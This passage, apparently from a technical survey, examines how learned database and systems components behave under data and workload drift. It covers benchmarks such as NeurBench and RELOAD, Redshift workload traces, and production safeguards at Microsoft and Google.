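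These techniques lose peak performance because they spend time discovering information that a good estimate would have provided. Haritsa therefore recommends the conventional optimizer when estimates are likely to be accurate and SpillBound when they aren't. He suggests that machine learning could make this choice, but the choice would be another prediction that can be wrong after a shift.

A database could also hedge by running the optimizer's plan and a bouquet side by side. If only one selectivity is uncertain and the two runs don't interfere with each other, giving the bouquet a share s of the machine means the query takes at most 1/(1 − s) times the ideal time when the estimate is right and at most 4/s times when it is wrong. Equal shares give limits of 2 and 8, while giving the bouquet a fifth of the machine gives 1.25 and 20. Choosing s is the same kind of choice as setting λ in ski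 rental, although a cleverer way of combining the plan and the bouquet might do better.

### What the proofs assume

The plan bouquet's guarantee requires a plan's cost to rise continuously as its conditions let more rows through, which Haritsa considers generally realistic for analytical queries. The guarantee also relies on the optimizer's cost formulas, so it doesn't cover a sudden shortage of memory. Some forms of data drift don't affect the guarantee. For example, if customers start buying cheaper parts, the true selectivity moves to another point in the range the bouquet already covers. But if the database grows much larger, the old budgets no longer cover all possible costs, and the database has to compute a new bouquet.

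Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that the guarantees usually leave out the computation needed to make predictions and retrain the model. A cache that makes a prediction at every request might miss less often and still be slower overall. The skier also has to choose λ before knowing how accurate the model is. Adjusting λ later requires some early sign of the error and a separate proof. A guarantee for one component also doesn't automatically extend to the whole system. For example, if a query takes 18 times as long as expected, a scheduler that relied on the expected time was also using a bad prediction.

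Each lower bound likewise applies only to a given problem, a given kind of prediction and a comparison with perfect knowledge of the future. The ski-rental theorem, for example, covers models that predict only the number of days, so it would not cover a model that also reliably indicated when it was unsure. Zhao, Tang and colleagues find matching upper and lower bounds for only a small set of well-defined problems, including ski rental and some forms of search. They list no such theorem for ALEX, the learned index mentioned earlier, and record only its measured performance.

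A lower bound also restricts only systems that are already close to it. Most conventional systems have not been proven optimal, so a learned replacement may improve on them on every workload. System C in the earlier example was faster than the conventional system B on all five workloads, and none of these theorems rules that out. An evaluator has to measure whether a particular learned system has given up robustness for its peak performance.

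## Controlled tests of databases, from performance cliffs to learned components

In a controlled test, experimenters change one condition and keep the others fixed, so they can trace a drop in performance to its cause. Tests of conventional databases are useful for judging learned ones because conventional components have performance cliffs too. A learned component only has to do better than the one it replaces.

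### Robustness maps

To draw a robustness map, Graefe and colleagues forced a database to use one execution plan, ran that plan under many conditions and plotted the running times. Their simplest map comes from a query on a table of about 60 million rows. The number of rows the query selects doubles with each measurement, from about 900 to the whole table.

Reading the entire table took the same time however many rows the query selected. An ordinary index scan, which finds the selected rows through an index and fetches them from the table, was faster for up to about 30,000 rows. Beyond that it slowed down so much that the plot doesn't cover its full range. If the query had selected every row, it would have taken hundreds of times as long as reading the entire table. An improved index scan stayed competitive up to about 4 million rows, and when the query selected every row, it took about 2.5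 times as long as reading the entire table.

If only the first two plans exist, the optimizer has to predict whether a query will return more than 30,000 rows, and a wrong prediction can make the query much slower. With the improved scan, it could skip the prediction and risk a slowdown of about 2.5 times. Graefe and colleagues hoped that a single plan might eventually be competitive over the whole range, so that the optimizer would not have to choose. Engineers can therefore improve robustness by reducing the slowdown that wrong predictions cause, as well as by making predictions more accurate.

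The curve of a plan's running time against the number of rows it returns can reveal a fault even without a comparison. Running time should never fall as the plan returns more rows, and each extra row should add no more time than the one before. The improved index scan failed the second check because its curve was flat at first and then rose steeply for very large results.

A second kind of map varies two conditions at once. For a query that filters on two columns, one index plan took between 4 and 890 seconds. Graefe and colleagues divided its time at each point by that of the fastest of seven plans to measure its slowdown. The plan was the fastest in a few separate areas, but at its worst point it took 101,000 times as long as the best plan, which must have finished in under 10 milliseconds.

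On another database, a sophisticated scan of a two-column index performed reasonably well over the entire map but was almost never the fastest plan. This is the tradeoff between peak performance and robustness in a system with no learned parts. The comparison covers only plans on the same database, so it doesn't show which database was faster.

Graefe and colleagues also predicted a cliff they had not yet measured. They expected some sorting programs to write their entire input to disk when it exceeds the available memory by even one record. If memory holds 10 million records, such a program writes nothing to disk when it sorts 10 million, but writes all 10,000,001 when there is one more. A program that degrades gracefully would write only the part that doesn't fit. The jump in sorting time that Wiener and colleagues measured fits this prediction.

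### Small changes to a workload

A robustness map excludes the optimizer from the test, and the number of measurements it needs grows rapidly with the number of conditions. The simplest map, which varies one condition, needs 17 measurements per plan. A grid of the same density would need 289 for two conditions and about 1.4 million for five.

It takes less work to start from a realistic workload and change it slightly. *Robust Query Processing in the Cloud* (Graefe, Lee and Sauer, 2024), the record of a 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, includes a proposal of this kind from a working group of nine researchers and engineers. Their benchmark would take any existing workload, such as TPC-H, make small changes to its queries or data, and check that performance changes only slightly. A single robustness score for the whole database would let evaluators compare different systems or successive versions of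 one. The record summarizes the idea but gives no formula for the score and no results.

If the benchmark changes ten characteristics one at a time, it needs only eleven runs, but it tests only workloads very similar to the original. For example, a 1% increase in data would expose the sorting cliff above only if the data already filled at least 99% of the memory. Like variance, the score could also favour a database that is equally slow on every workload.

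Run-to-run noise also makes small changes hard to detect. If repeated runs vary by 3%, an evaluator needs about 70 runs of each version before a 1% difference in speed exceeds two standard errors. Cliffs are much easier to detect because the change is large.

A learned system's performance can also vary when the workload stays the same. Another group at the seminar considered tuning tools that use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Such a tool creates and drops indexes to see which ones help, so the same query can be fast one hour and slow the next. The group built a prototype that tries indexes on only part of the data. In its first experiments, the prototype still found the best indexes, and performance was much steadier. An evaluator who perturbs the workload of such a system should also run the original workload for the same length of time, to see how much of the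 variation comes from the learning itself.

### How NeurBench generates drift

*Towards a Benchmark for Learned Systems* (Bindschaedler, Kipf and colleagues, 2021) was an early step toward a benchmark designed for learned systems. The more recent NeurBench, by Zhao and colleagues, lets the experimenter set the drift factor d from 0 to 1.

To compute d for a database, NeurBench sorts continuous numbers into bins, records how often each value occurs in each column, and treats the columns as independent. It describes a workload in the same way, using a table with one row per query and columns for the tables the query joins, its filter conditions and the time since the previous query.

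Copying real changes would limit the test to drifts that have already happened, so NeurBench generates new data with a diffusion model. During training, the software adds random noise to real rows in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has produced new, realistic rows. A second network, the "drifter", steers each of these steps towards data with the requested drift factor. Its training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

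- the squared difference between the requested d and the d of the generated data
- the change in the correlations between columns
- the distance from real data recorded at a later date

The last penalty makes the generated data change in a direction that real data have taken. It is needed because infinitely many databases have the same drift factor relative to the original. A result at d = 0.3 therefore applies only to one kind of change of that size.

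Zhao and colleagues checked the generator on IMDB, a database of films. They trained it on data from 2013 to 2016, generated a version for 2017 and compared it with the real 2017 data. Learned optimizers trained on the original data slowed down in much the same way on both. Slowdowns on generated and real data were also similar in a test using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. These checks support the generator for changes over a year or so. The evidence for its most severe setting, d = 0.5, is weaker, because Zhao and colleagues use 0.05 as an example of one year's drift in the film data.

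Computing d from each column separately misses changes in how the columns relate to each other. Suppose half of a shop's orders are large and go by express delivery, while the other half are small and go by standard post. A year later, the large ones go by standard post and the small ones by express. Each column still splits evenly, so d is 0, but a query for large express orders, which used to return half the table, now returns nothing. Computing d from both columns together would give 1.

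The generator tends to avoid such changes because its training penalizes them. Zhao and colleagues argue that real data mostly keep their correlations; highly rated films, for example, continue to attract more votes. That is reasonable for ordinary growth, but the tests therefore hardly cover a change in business rules like the one in the shop, and such a change could seriously mislead an optimizer.

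### Learned optimizers on drifted data

NeurBench tests three learned optimizers, with the conventional optimizer in PostgreSQL as the baseline.

| Optimizer | How it finds candidate plans | How it chooses among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bao | Switches features of PostgreSQL's optimizer on or off | Predicts each plan's running time |
| Balsa | Builds plans itself, step by step | Predicts each plan's running time |
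| Lero | Scales PostgreSQL's row estimates up and down | Compares plans in pairs and ranks them |

Zhao and colleagues trained each optimizer on the original film data and tested it, without retraining, at drift factors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The queries came from the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), a set of 113 complex queries on the film data. Training took 1,500 query executions for Bao, 33,900 for Balsa and at least 1,500 for Lero. Before the tests, they updated PostgreSQL's statistics on the drifted data, so the baseline had current information while the learned models were out of date. This setup fairly represents a database whose operators refresh the statistics regularly but rarely retrain a model.

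As drift increased, all three learned optimizers took longer and their predictions became less accurate. Lero's score for how often the best plan was among its top three fell from 0.646 on the original data to 0.478, 0.407 and 0.389. About two thirds of that decline had occurred at d = 0.1, so a test that started at 0.3 would not have shown how sensitive the model is to mild drift.

Balsa's accuracy declined the most, and its speedups over PostgreSQL varied much more than Bao's. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Balsa's independence from PostgreSQL, whose updated row estimates can still help Bao. For one query, Bao turned off index scans before the drift, but after the drift it turned off nested-loop joins, a method of combining tables. Balsa produced the same plan both times.

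However, some of Balsa's variance came from queries on which it beat PostgreSQL by a larger margin than the other optimizers did. The comparison therefore shows that Balsa was less predictable, but not necessarily slower.

Zhao and colleagues gave Bao the ranking model from Lero to separate the effect of how a system chooses a plan from the effect of which candidate plans it has. The modified Bao slowed down less under drift, which the researchers describe as a slight gain in robustness, but it was less competitive on the original data.

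A system that slows down less under drift isn't necessarily faster. Suppose drift raises one optimizer's total time from 100 to 150 seconds and another's from 130 to 150. The second slows by about 15% instead of 50%, but it is slower before the drift and no faster afterwards. An operator would gain nothing from its robustness unless the drift became more severe.

Databases usually grow as their data distribution changes, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the two effects separately. Adding data with almost no change in distribution slowed the learned optimizers somewhat. Changing the distribution without changing the size also slowed them, and doing both slowed them more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the change in distribution was the main cause of the slowdown.

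For workload drift, they reversed the test, training the optimizers on queries with altered join patterns and always testing them on the original ones. The test queries were therefore equally difficult at every drift level, so any difference in running time came from the training. Balsa again slowed down the most.

### Learned indexes under drift

In the index tests, Zhao and colleagues loaded keys from a Facebook dataset, then inserted and deleted keys until the data reached the chosen drift factor. They kept the number of keys constant and measured how quickly each index found individual keys. They used the B+-tree as the baseline.

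The next table gives the average search bound, which measures how much searching remains once the index has reached the final node. LIPP has no final search, so the table gives its average number of levels instead. The last column is the coefficient of variation over the four conditions.

| Index | Original | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B+-tree | 3.47 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 3.65 | 0.02 |
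| ALEX | 3.43 | 4.09 | 4.13 | 4.22 | 0.08 |
| XIndex | 4.56 | 5.18 | 11.62 | 12.84 | 0.43 |
| LIPP (levels) | 2.28 | 2.84 | 2.98 | 3.23 | 0.12 |

ALEX starts with a slightly smaller search bound than the B+-tree but has a larger one by d = 0.1. XIndex collects new keys in a side buffer, which grows under drift. XIndex's search bound more than doubles between d = 0.1 and d = 0.3, then rises only a little. Without measurements between those two points, an evaluator can't tell whether the increase is gradual or a cliff.

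These internal measures help explain a slowdown but are less reliable for comparing indexes. XIndex had by far the largest increase, but LIPP lost the most throughput. The nodes LIPP adds for colliding keys make its tree deeper and every search longer. The B+-tree's throughput stayed fairly steady.

Zhao and colleagues also see a tradeoff between steadiness and speed. ALEX and XIndex, which use different types of node for navigating and for storing keys, were generally steadier than LIPP, which uses one type for both, but the steadier designs may not be the fastest when the data don't drift.

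Results are harder to interpret for Polyjuice, which learns how to keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with one another. The experimenters increased the arrival rate of transactions and retrained Polyjuice after each change. Its throughput rose with drift, but only because there were more transactions to process. Polyjuice also needed longer to find a good policy after a larger change, which is a more useful result. Transactions can finish within milliseconds, so a database might process many of them with an outdated policy before retraining is complete.

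### Retraining and switching between optimizers

Retraining largely restored the query optimizers' performance. Zhao and colleagues added drifted data continuously and retrained each model after a fixed number of queries, and the optimizers regained their advantage over PostgreSQL. Zhao and colleagues limit this conclusion to gradual drift and to operators with enough computing resources. After a sudden change, the database would first have to run many queries with poor plans to collect new training data.

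They also tried to avoid retraining by using a router, a model that sends each query to the optimizer it predicts will be fastest under the current drift. At d = 0.5, the router's choices were 15% faster than PostgreSQL's, even though none of the optimizers had been trained on the drifted data.

That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on an unexpected change. The router had learned from running times measured at drift factors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so it already had information about the condition it was tested on. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried three drifts that the router had not seen, and the gain over PostgreSQL was at most 12%. One had a drift factor of 0.4, halfway between two levels in the training data. The other two, a larger extrapolation of the film data and a drift pattern borrowed from Stack Exchange, were more demanding tests.

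A similar prototype for indexes chooses each node's size and splitting rule according to the drift. Its training data also came from drift levels 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. It was 32% faster than the next-best learned index at d = 0.5 and up to 24% faster under drifts it had not seen. The results for both prototypes suggest that different designs fail under different conditions, so a system that can choose among them may be faster than any single design. But evaluators have to test such a system on changes unlike those in its training data.

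### Unfamiliar queries and unstable training

Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *RELOAD*, tested the same optimizers with a different idea of robustness and reached a different ranking. They kept the data fixed and used test queries whose templates were absent from the training set. They tracked each test query's running time throughout training and counted two kinds of failure. In a plateau, the optimizer never beats PostgreSQL on the query. In a rebound, it beats PostgreSQL at first and later becomes slower again.

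RELOAD is a pair of training methods that engineers can add to an existing optimizer. The first stores parts of previously executed plans and reuses them in training, favoring those that are recent or that the model predicted badly. The second groups queries by complexity and uses the groups to find a better starting point for the model. The next table gives the number of failures among 26 test queries from JOB. LOGER is an optimizer that considers a restricted range of plans, and LIMAO is a version of Balsa designed to keep learning as the workload changes.

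| Optimizer | Plateaus | Rebounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| LOGER | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| LIMAO | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Balsa | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| LIMAO with RELOAD | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Balsa with RELOAD | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Bao was steadier than Balsa in NeurBench, but here it has the most failures. NeurBench's main comparison changes the data, while this test changes the queries. Lee and colleagues also count any slowdown beyond the noise as a failure, so an optimizer that is 5% slower than PostgreSQL on 22 queries does worse on this measure than one that is 50 times slower on nine. Bao stays close to PostgreSQL's own plans, so it could have many small regressions and still be more predictable than Balsa.

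Lee and colleagues ran each PostgreSQL plan ten times and treated differences of up to two standard deviations as noise. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this allowance will have been too narrow for some queries and too wide for others. Repeating the training six times and using the median reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

RELOAD nevertheless improved Balsa substantially, cutting its failures on JOB from 16 to 9. The entire reduction came from rebounds. With RELOAD, Balsa ran the test queries in 64% of PostgreSQL's time and caught up with PostgreSQL after 4.7 hours of training instead of 5.3. Here, greater robustness did not visibly reduce speed, which suggests that plain Balsa was not close to any unavoidable limit on achieving both.

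The advantage was smaller on the other benchmarks. On TPC-DS, Balsa's failures fell from 6 to 4 out of 15, and its total time was 2% longer than PostgreSQL's. LIMAO had 8 failures with or without RELOAD. A third benchmark had only three test queries, too few to distinguish the methods.

None of these tests includes data drift. Old training examples prevent rebounds by keeping the model from forgetting, but some of those examples would be wrong after the data changes. RELOAD's preference for recent examples might compensate. An evaluator could test this by running RELOAD on NeurBench's drifted data.

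### Changing the plan during execution

The optimizers described so far choose a complete plan before the query starts. *LQRS* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimizer that can also revise the plan while the query is running. It works with Spark SQL, a database engine that splits a query into stages and spreads the work over several machines. After each stage, the engine has an exact count of the rows that stage produced. Spark SQL already uses these counts to change how it joins tables, but it can't change the order of the joins.

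LQRS sends the counts to a learned model, which can move a table earlier in the order or leave the plan unchanged. In one example, reading a table produced a single row. LQRS moved that table forward, and the query took 15.2 seconds, compared with 33.5 for Spark SQL and 21.5 for Lero. Like SpillBound, LQRS measures the true sizes by running part of the query, but it has no proven limit on its slowdown.

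He and colleagues first compared five methods on queries like those used for training. AutoSteer learns which of the engine's optimization rules to switch off. SSA uses a fixed rule, with no learning, to reorder the rest of the query during execution. The table gives total times in seconds for four sets of queries. ExtJOB uses the same film data as JOB but quite different queries, and STACK uses Stack Exchange data.

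| Method | JOB | ExtJOB | STACK | TPC-H | Worst slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark SQL | 5,821 | 694 | 13,149 | 2,954 | 3.8 |
| Lero | 33,212 | 753 | 4,232 | 2,625 | 10.8 |
| AutoSteer | 7,793 | 903 | 13,026 | 3,010 | 3.7 |
| SSA | 3,124 | 651 | 7,934 | 4,896 | 2.3 |
| LQRS | 3,070 | 556 | 3,504 | 2,471 | 1.0 |

LQRS is the fastest on every benchmark, but SSA comes within 2% of it on JOB, so most of the gain there seems to come from revising the plan during execution rather than from learning. SSA is much less reliable on the other benchmarks and takes nearly twice as long as LQRS on TPC-H.

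Totals can also hide individual regressions. He et al. write that LQRS produced no inferior plans in the tests, but they describe one JOB query for which it put the wrong table first. The resulting plan moved nearly three times as much data between machines as the original plan.

Lero spent about 30,100 of its 33,212 seconds on JOB choosing plans. The remaining 3,100 or so would put it well ahead of Spark SQL, but that figure is uncertain because the experimenters capped each query at 300 seconds and Lero averaged 294. NeurBench leaves planning time out of its results for all the learned optimizers, so the running times it reports may be shorter than what a user would experience. The difference is probably smaller for Bao, which considers far fewer plans for each query.

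He and colleagues then tested LQRS and Lero under drift. For data drift, they trained both systems on the part of the film database covering releases up to 1950 (less than 10% of the data) or up to 1980 (about 30%), and tested them on the full database. For workload drift, they trained on JOB queries and tested on ExtJOB, or the reverse.

LQRS was faster than Lero in all of these tests and faster than Spark SQL in all but one. But it lost more of its performance than Lero did, with a largest drop of 34.9%, compared with 7.5% to 10.8% for Lero, depending on the setting. Lero is clearly more robust if slope is the only measure, but LQRS is the better choice for running time both before and after the shift.

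The ExtJOB totals show how both can be true. If LQRS's 556 seconds rose by 34.9%, it would take about 750 seconds. That is slightly less than Lero takes without drift, but more than the 694 seconds taken by Spark SQL, which has no learned model to become outdated. LQRS fell behind Spark SQL in only one test, a drift test with training on ExtJOB queries and films up to 1950.

As in NeurBench's experiment on the two versions of Bao, the optimizer with the better peak performance lost more of it under drift. But LQRS outperformed Lero both in ordinary use and under drift, so these results don't show that an operator has to accept lower performance in ordinary use to get higher performance under drift.

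He and colleagues attribute the larger drop to how the two optimizers learn. After a shift, the best plan may require an action that LQRS rarely tried in training. Lero has nearly always explored that plan as a candidate, even if it chose another at the time. Balsa has the same weakness as LQRS because it searches a very large range of plans and can try only a few.

Restricting a learned optimizer's options can make it steadier. When He and colleagues also let LQRS force the engine to copy a whole table to every machine, it often did so with tables that were far too large, and its performance fluctuated widely during training. LOGER considers a restricted range of plans too, but it still failed on 21 of the 26 unfamiliar queries in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

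## Evidence from deployed systems

In the tests above, the experimenters chose how much the data and queries would change. Records from production databases show how much both change in practice, and a few companies have described how they keep learned components from slowing their customers' work.

### How much real workloads change

*Why TPC Is Not Enough* (van Renen, Horn and colleagues, 2024) compares the TPC-H and TPC-DS benchmarks with a month of records from customers' clusters on Amazon Redshift, a cloud database for analytical queries. A cluster is a group of machines that runs one database.

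| | Redshift | TPC-H | TPC-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats of earlier queries | 80% on half of the clusters | None in one run | None in one run |
| Queries that write data | 39% | 24% | 21% |
| Running time spent on read-only queries | 29% | 92% | 87% |
| Queries that finish within 0.1 seconds | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries that take over 10 minutes | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |

A query counts as a repeat if the same text has run before. If five different queries run 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times, three of the eight runs are repeats, a rate of 37.5%. On Redshift the rate is similar over a day and over a month, and more than half of the repeating queries typically run again within 100 seconds.

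So much repetition favours learned systems, because most requests resemble ones they have already seen. But even when 80% of a cluster's queries are repeats, the rest are new, and a repeated query may need a new answer. Redshift stores recent results for reuse but can answer only about 20% of queries from them. When it failed to store a result, the most common reason was that another transaction was updating one of the tables. Many other results were not stored because the queries used values that change, such as today's date.

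The number of queries per day was fairly steady, and in about three quarters of clusters it fluctuated less than in an example cluster that was just quieter at weekends. The load varied much more within a day. One cluster had a huge spike around 4 a.m., and over 20% of clusters had an even more uneven load. The standard benchmarks apply a constant load for a few hours at most.

The stored data changed slowly, as 87% of tables had no insertions or deletions and only about 3% grew. Sudden changes in load therefore seem routine, while data drift as severe as NeurBench's highest setting is probably rare within a month. However, these figures weight every table equally, and the few growing ones may be among the most heavily used.

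Amazon Science's *Redset*, a public sample from the same source, contains three months of query records from 200 clusters of each of Redshift's two types, though Amazon does not present it as representative. It omits the data and the query text, so researchers cannot simply replay the queries. For the first version of Redbench, Krid and colleagues replaced each recorded query with one from an existing benchmark. They chose three customers from each of ten bands of repetition rates, from 0–10% to 90–100%, so the workloads cover the range of repetition rates but do not reflect how common each rate is among customers.

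*Redbench: Workload Synthesis From Cloud Traces* (Wehrstein et al., 2025) presents a later version of Redbench that also generates new queries and includes writes. Wehrstein and colleagues recreated the workload of a cluster on which 73% of read queries were repeats, or 72% excluding repeats that followed a write to the same tables. For comparison, they built a simple imitation that cycled through benchmark queries with the same proportions of reads and writes. In the imitation, 74% of read queries were repeats, but every repeat followed a write to the same tables, so a database could never have reused a result. Two workloads can therefore have nearly the same repetition rate and affect a system very differently.

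On two commercial databases, storing query results brought no improvement on standard benchmarks but sped up Redbench workloads, by a factor of three or more in the best cases. Some of this gain may depend on how Redbench generates its queries, because the method that reuses benchmark queries raises the repetition rate from 73% to 98%. Wehrstein and colleagues ran the queries one after another and shortened the idle periods, so these tests did not measure how the databases perform under bursts of queries.

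Users adapt their queries to the database, so a trace partly reflects the system that produced it. In *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*, Marcus, Tao and colleagues compared eight vendors whose median weekly query repetition rates ranged from 58% to 75%. Rates were higher where a new query took longer to start, perhaps because users avoid new queries on those systems. This evidence is weak because it covers only eight vendors, which may attract different customers. In another case, a vendor sped up queries that compute totals by year, month and day at once. The share of customers using them rose from about 2% to 6% within 16 weeks, although the vendor's announcement of the change may have prompted some to try them. An evaluator relying on traces from before the change would have given these queries too little weight.

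### Steered query optimization at Microsoft

Microsoft's SCOPE system runs hundreds of thousands of data-processing jobs a day, and more than 60% of them are recurring, meaning they run the same script on new data. SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules for building a plan. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, a learned component that decides whether to switch one of these rules on or off for a recurring job.

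The idea comes from Bao, which chooses among 48 combinations of settings, but 256 rules allow 2²⁵⁶ combinations. An earlier Microsoft system changed several rules at once and cut some running times by up to 90%, but when a job became slower, engineers could hardly tell why. A change to a single rule is easier to explain and undo.

QO-Advisor goes through five steps every day:

1. It finds the rules that can change each job's plan, about ten on average.
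2. A model picks one rule to change, or none. The model is a contextual bandit, which learns from the results of its own choices and occasionally tries alternatives.
3. The optimizer recompiles the job, and QO-Advisor drops the change if the estimated cost has not fallen.
4. A test service runs one job of each type with and without the change, outside production.
5. A second model uses the amounts of data read and written in the test to predict the future saving in processing time. QO-Advisor adopts the change only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.

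The third step is not enough by itself, because over 40% of jobs with large improvements in estimated cost ran slower in a test. But it makes the fourth step practical. When Zhang and colleagues picked rules at random and ignored the estimates, some plans were so slow that testing, which usually takes half a day, was still unfinished after three days.

A single test run is unreliable too. More than 40% of jobs became slower when the engineers repeated the comparison a week later. To measure the noise, they ran the same jobs ten times without any change, and the running time of over 90% varied by more than 5%. Changes that do best in one run may therefore owe part of their result to luck. Processing time, the total CPU and input/output time on all machines, varied less, so they made it the main target.

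Zhang and colleagues report results for the 70 jobs that received a change on one day. Total processing time fell by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%. More than 80% of the jobs used less processing time, and the worst increase was 15%, compared with 100% in the earlier system. About 20% of the jobs took longer to finish, by up to about 45%. Some of these slowdowns may be due to noise, which alone would make about half of all jobs look slower after a change that had no effect.

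These precautions also limit the benefit. QO-Advisor usually finds a change for only about 5% of jobs. If those jobs are of average size, saving 14.3% on them saves about 0.7% across the whole workload. Some of the remaining jobs may have had no better plan, but the 10% threshold also rejects real but smaller savings. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much saving is lost this way.

All of these results come from a test environment. Microsoft enabled QO-Advisor by default for this workload in November 2021 based on these results, so they are better evidence of what the company expected than of what its customers experienced.

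### Making wrong predictions less harmful

QO-Advisor is designed to catch bad choices before they are used. In *Has Machine Learning for Systems Reached an Inflection Point?*, Maas (2025) of Google DeepMind recommends another approach, which is to combine a model with an algorithm that tolerates its errors, so that a wrong prediction does little damage.

Memory allocation is one example. A program gets memory from the operating system in large pages, and it can return a page only when every object on it is gone. A single long-lived object can therefore prevent the program from returning a nearly empty page. Google's learned allocator predicts how long an object will last from the names of the functions that led to the request. The name "ParseContext", for instance, suggests temporary data. The allocator groups objects with similar predicted lifetimes and fills gaps with shorter-lived ones.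 A wrong prediction wastes some memory, but the program still runs correctly.

Google uses the same idea to place virtual machines, which are software computers that share a physical host. A model predicts how long each one will run, and the scheduler tries to place them so that whole hosts become empty. An earlier method grouped virtual machines with similar end times. If one ran longer than predicted, its host stayed occupied longer, and the scheduler could add others that matched the later end time.

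*LAVA* (2024) tolerates larger errors in predicted lifetimes. It sorts machines by predicted lifetime into four classes: under 1 hour, 1–10 hours, 10–100 hours and 100–1,000 hours. An empty host takes the class of the first machine placed on it. The scheduler later fills gaps on the host with machines from lower classes, which should last at most about a tenth as long. If a host will be busy for another 60 hours and receives a machine predicted to last 5 hours, the new machine delays the host from emptying only if it runs for more than 60 hours, twelve times its predicted lifetime.

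The model also predicts a distribution of lifetimes instead of a single number, and updates it as a machine runs. For example, if machines of some type usually last either one hour or a month, one still running after two hours will probably last a month. The scheduler can use the updated prediction in later placements.

A stricter safeguard lets the model suggest choices but has another program check them. Maas describes a compiler for machine-learning chips that must fit blocks of data into limited memory. A search program proposes a position for each block, and a constraint solver rejects any position that breaks the limits. When the search gets stuck, a learned model can choose how many earlier placements to undo. A bad choice makes compilation slower, but it cannot produce an invalid layout.

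### Falling back to the baseline

If a system can recognize that a prediction is unreliable, it can use a conventional rule instead. In *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, Gohil, Dev and colleagues tested this with data from Google's servers. Their models predict how much memory bandwidth (the rate at which data move to and from memory) a mix of programs will use, which helps a scheduler avoid overloading a server. The best ordinary model's error averaged 6.6% on the four server types in its training data and 56% on a fifth type, Amber.

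The researchers then trained a Bayesian neural network, which makes a slightly different prediction each time it runs. They ran it 100 times on each input and measured its uncertainty by the standard deviation of the predictions. Its average error rose from 8.7% on familiar servers to 47.7% on Amber, while its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second. With an uncertainty threshold of 5 gigabytes per second, a scheduler would generally use the model on familiar servers and its conventional rule on Amber.

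New hardware did not always cause large errors. When Gohil and colleagues trained the network on only two server types, its errors on two others were 12.8% and 11.8%, with uncertainties of 1.9 and 3.4. Both uncertainties were below the threshold of 5, so the scheduler would have kept using the network. However, the server type with the smaller error had the higher uncertainty, so uncertainty detects large shifts better than it ranks small ones.

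The check reduces accuracy in ordinary use, where the Bayesian network has an error of 8.7%, compared with 7.0% for an ordinary neural network. The Bayesian network also takes 600 milliseconds to process a batch of 512 inputs, which is too long for very fast scheduling decisions. The fallback helps only if the conventional rule does better than the model on the unfamiliar servers, which the experiment did not test.

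Suppose an operator uses the learned system A from the earlier example but falls back to the conventional system B on workloads where A would be slower. The scores are then 120, 100, 70, 49 and 48 requests per second. The mean rises from A's 70 to 77.4 and the minimum from 20 to 48.

If the check is too cautious and allows A only on workload 1, the minimum is still 48 but the mean drops to 63.6, lower than with A alone. The variance is about 800 both with this check and with A alone, so it does not reflect the drop in the mean. If the check instead misses only workload 5, the mean is 71.8 and the minimum stays at 20. An evaluator should therefore report how often a system falls back unnecessarily and how often it fails to fall back when it should.

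### Retraining and gradual release

Retraining can restore a model's accuracy, but Gohil and colleagues point out that it happens only after the system has acted on wrong predictions. A retrained model may also introduce new regressions, so Google treats each update to the virtual-machine model as a change to the scheduler. Engineers train each new model offline, test it on past data, release it gradually and watch for regressions. Maas says a model stays up to date for months.

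Google ships the model with the scheduler so that both go through the same tests, but the model may be out of date by the time it is used. Releasing it separately would allow faster updates, but a new model could break assumptions that engineers had checked for the old one. Where workloads change quickly, Maas suggests putting the model in the application instead of the shared system. In a storage service, for example, each application would supply its own predictions about its files.

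Gradual release limits how many users a bad model affects, and some faults appear quickly. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, there is a 95% chance of seeing it within 3,000 requests. A Google cluster receives 10 to 100 scheduling requests per second, so it reaches 3,000 in at most five minutes. But a badly placed virtual machine may do no harm until days later, when it prevents a host from becoming empty. The gradual release has to last long enough for such delayed effects to appear.

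Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, describes detecting drift and retraining, checking and releasing models as continuous work that fixed rules never require. He expects AI agents that write ordinary code to avoid much of this work, because engineers can test the code before release and no model has to run for every request. But code that an agent has tuned on old traces can still overfit them, so evaluators would also need to test it on other workloads.

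### Why operators watch the slowest requests

Operators usually track the 99th percentile of response times, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Variance is less useful here because a few very long requests can dominate it. Suppose 980 of 1,000 requests take 0.1 seconds, 19 take 2 seconds, and one request for a large report takes an hour. If the 19 requests slow to 20 seconds, the 99th percentile rises from 2 seconds to 20, but the variance rises by less than 0.04%.

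Query running times on Redshift are similarly uneven. According to van Renen and colleagues, the median is 0.1 seconds, the 99th percentile is 26 seconds and the 99.9th is 203 seconds. Fewer than 0.1% of queries take more than ten minutes, but they account for about 41% of the total running time.

The slowest 1% of requests can affect far more than 1% of users. If a dashboard sends 20 independent queries, there is an 18% chance that at least one is among the slowest 1%. Van Renen and colleagues add that the most important customers often have the most extreme workloads, because those customers tend to be the largest.

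Training a model to do well on average does not protect slow requests. They are rare in the training data, and Tan notes that training will worsen results on them if doing so slightly improves the average. Kraska makes a related criticism of research on learned row estimates, noting that one study that found better average performance on some datasets did not evaluate the slowest queries.

Percentiles can hide regressions too. If one customer's query slows from 0.1 to 20 seconds while another's speeds up from 20 to 0.1, neither the 99th percentile nor the variance changes, but the first customer will still complain. Operators therefore also compare each query with its own earlier performance and count the regressions.

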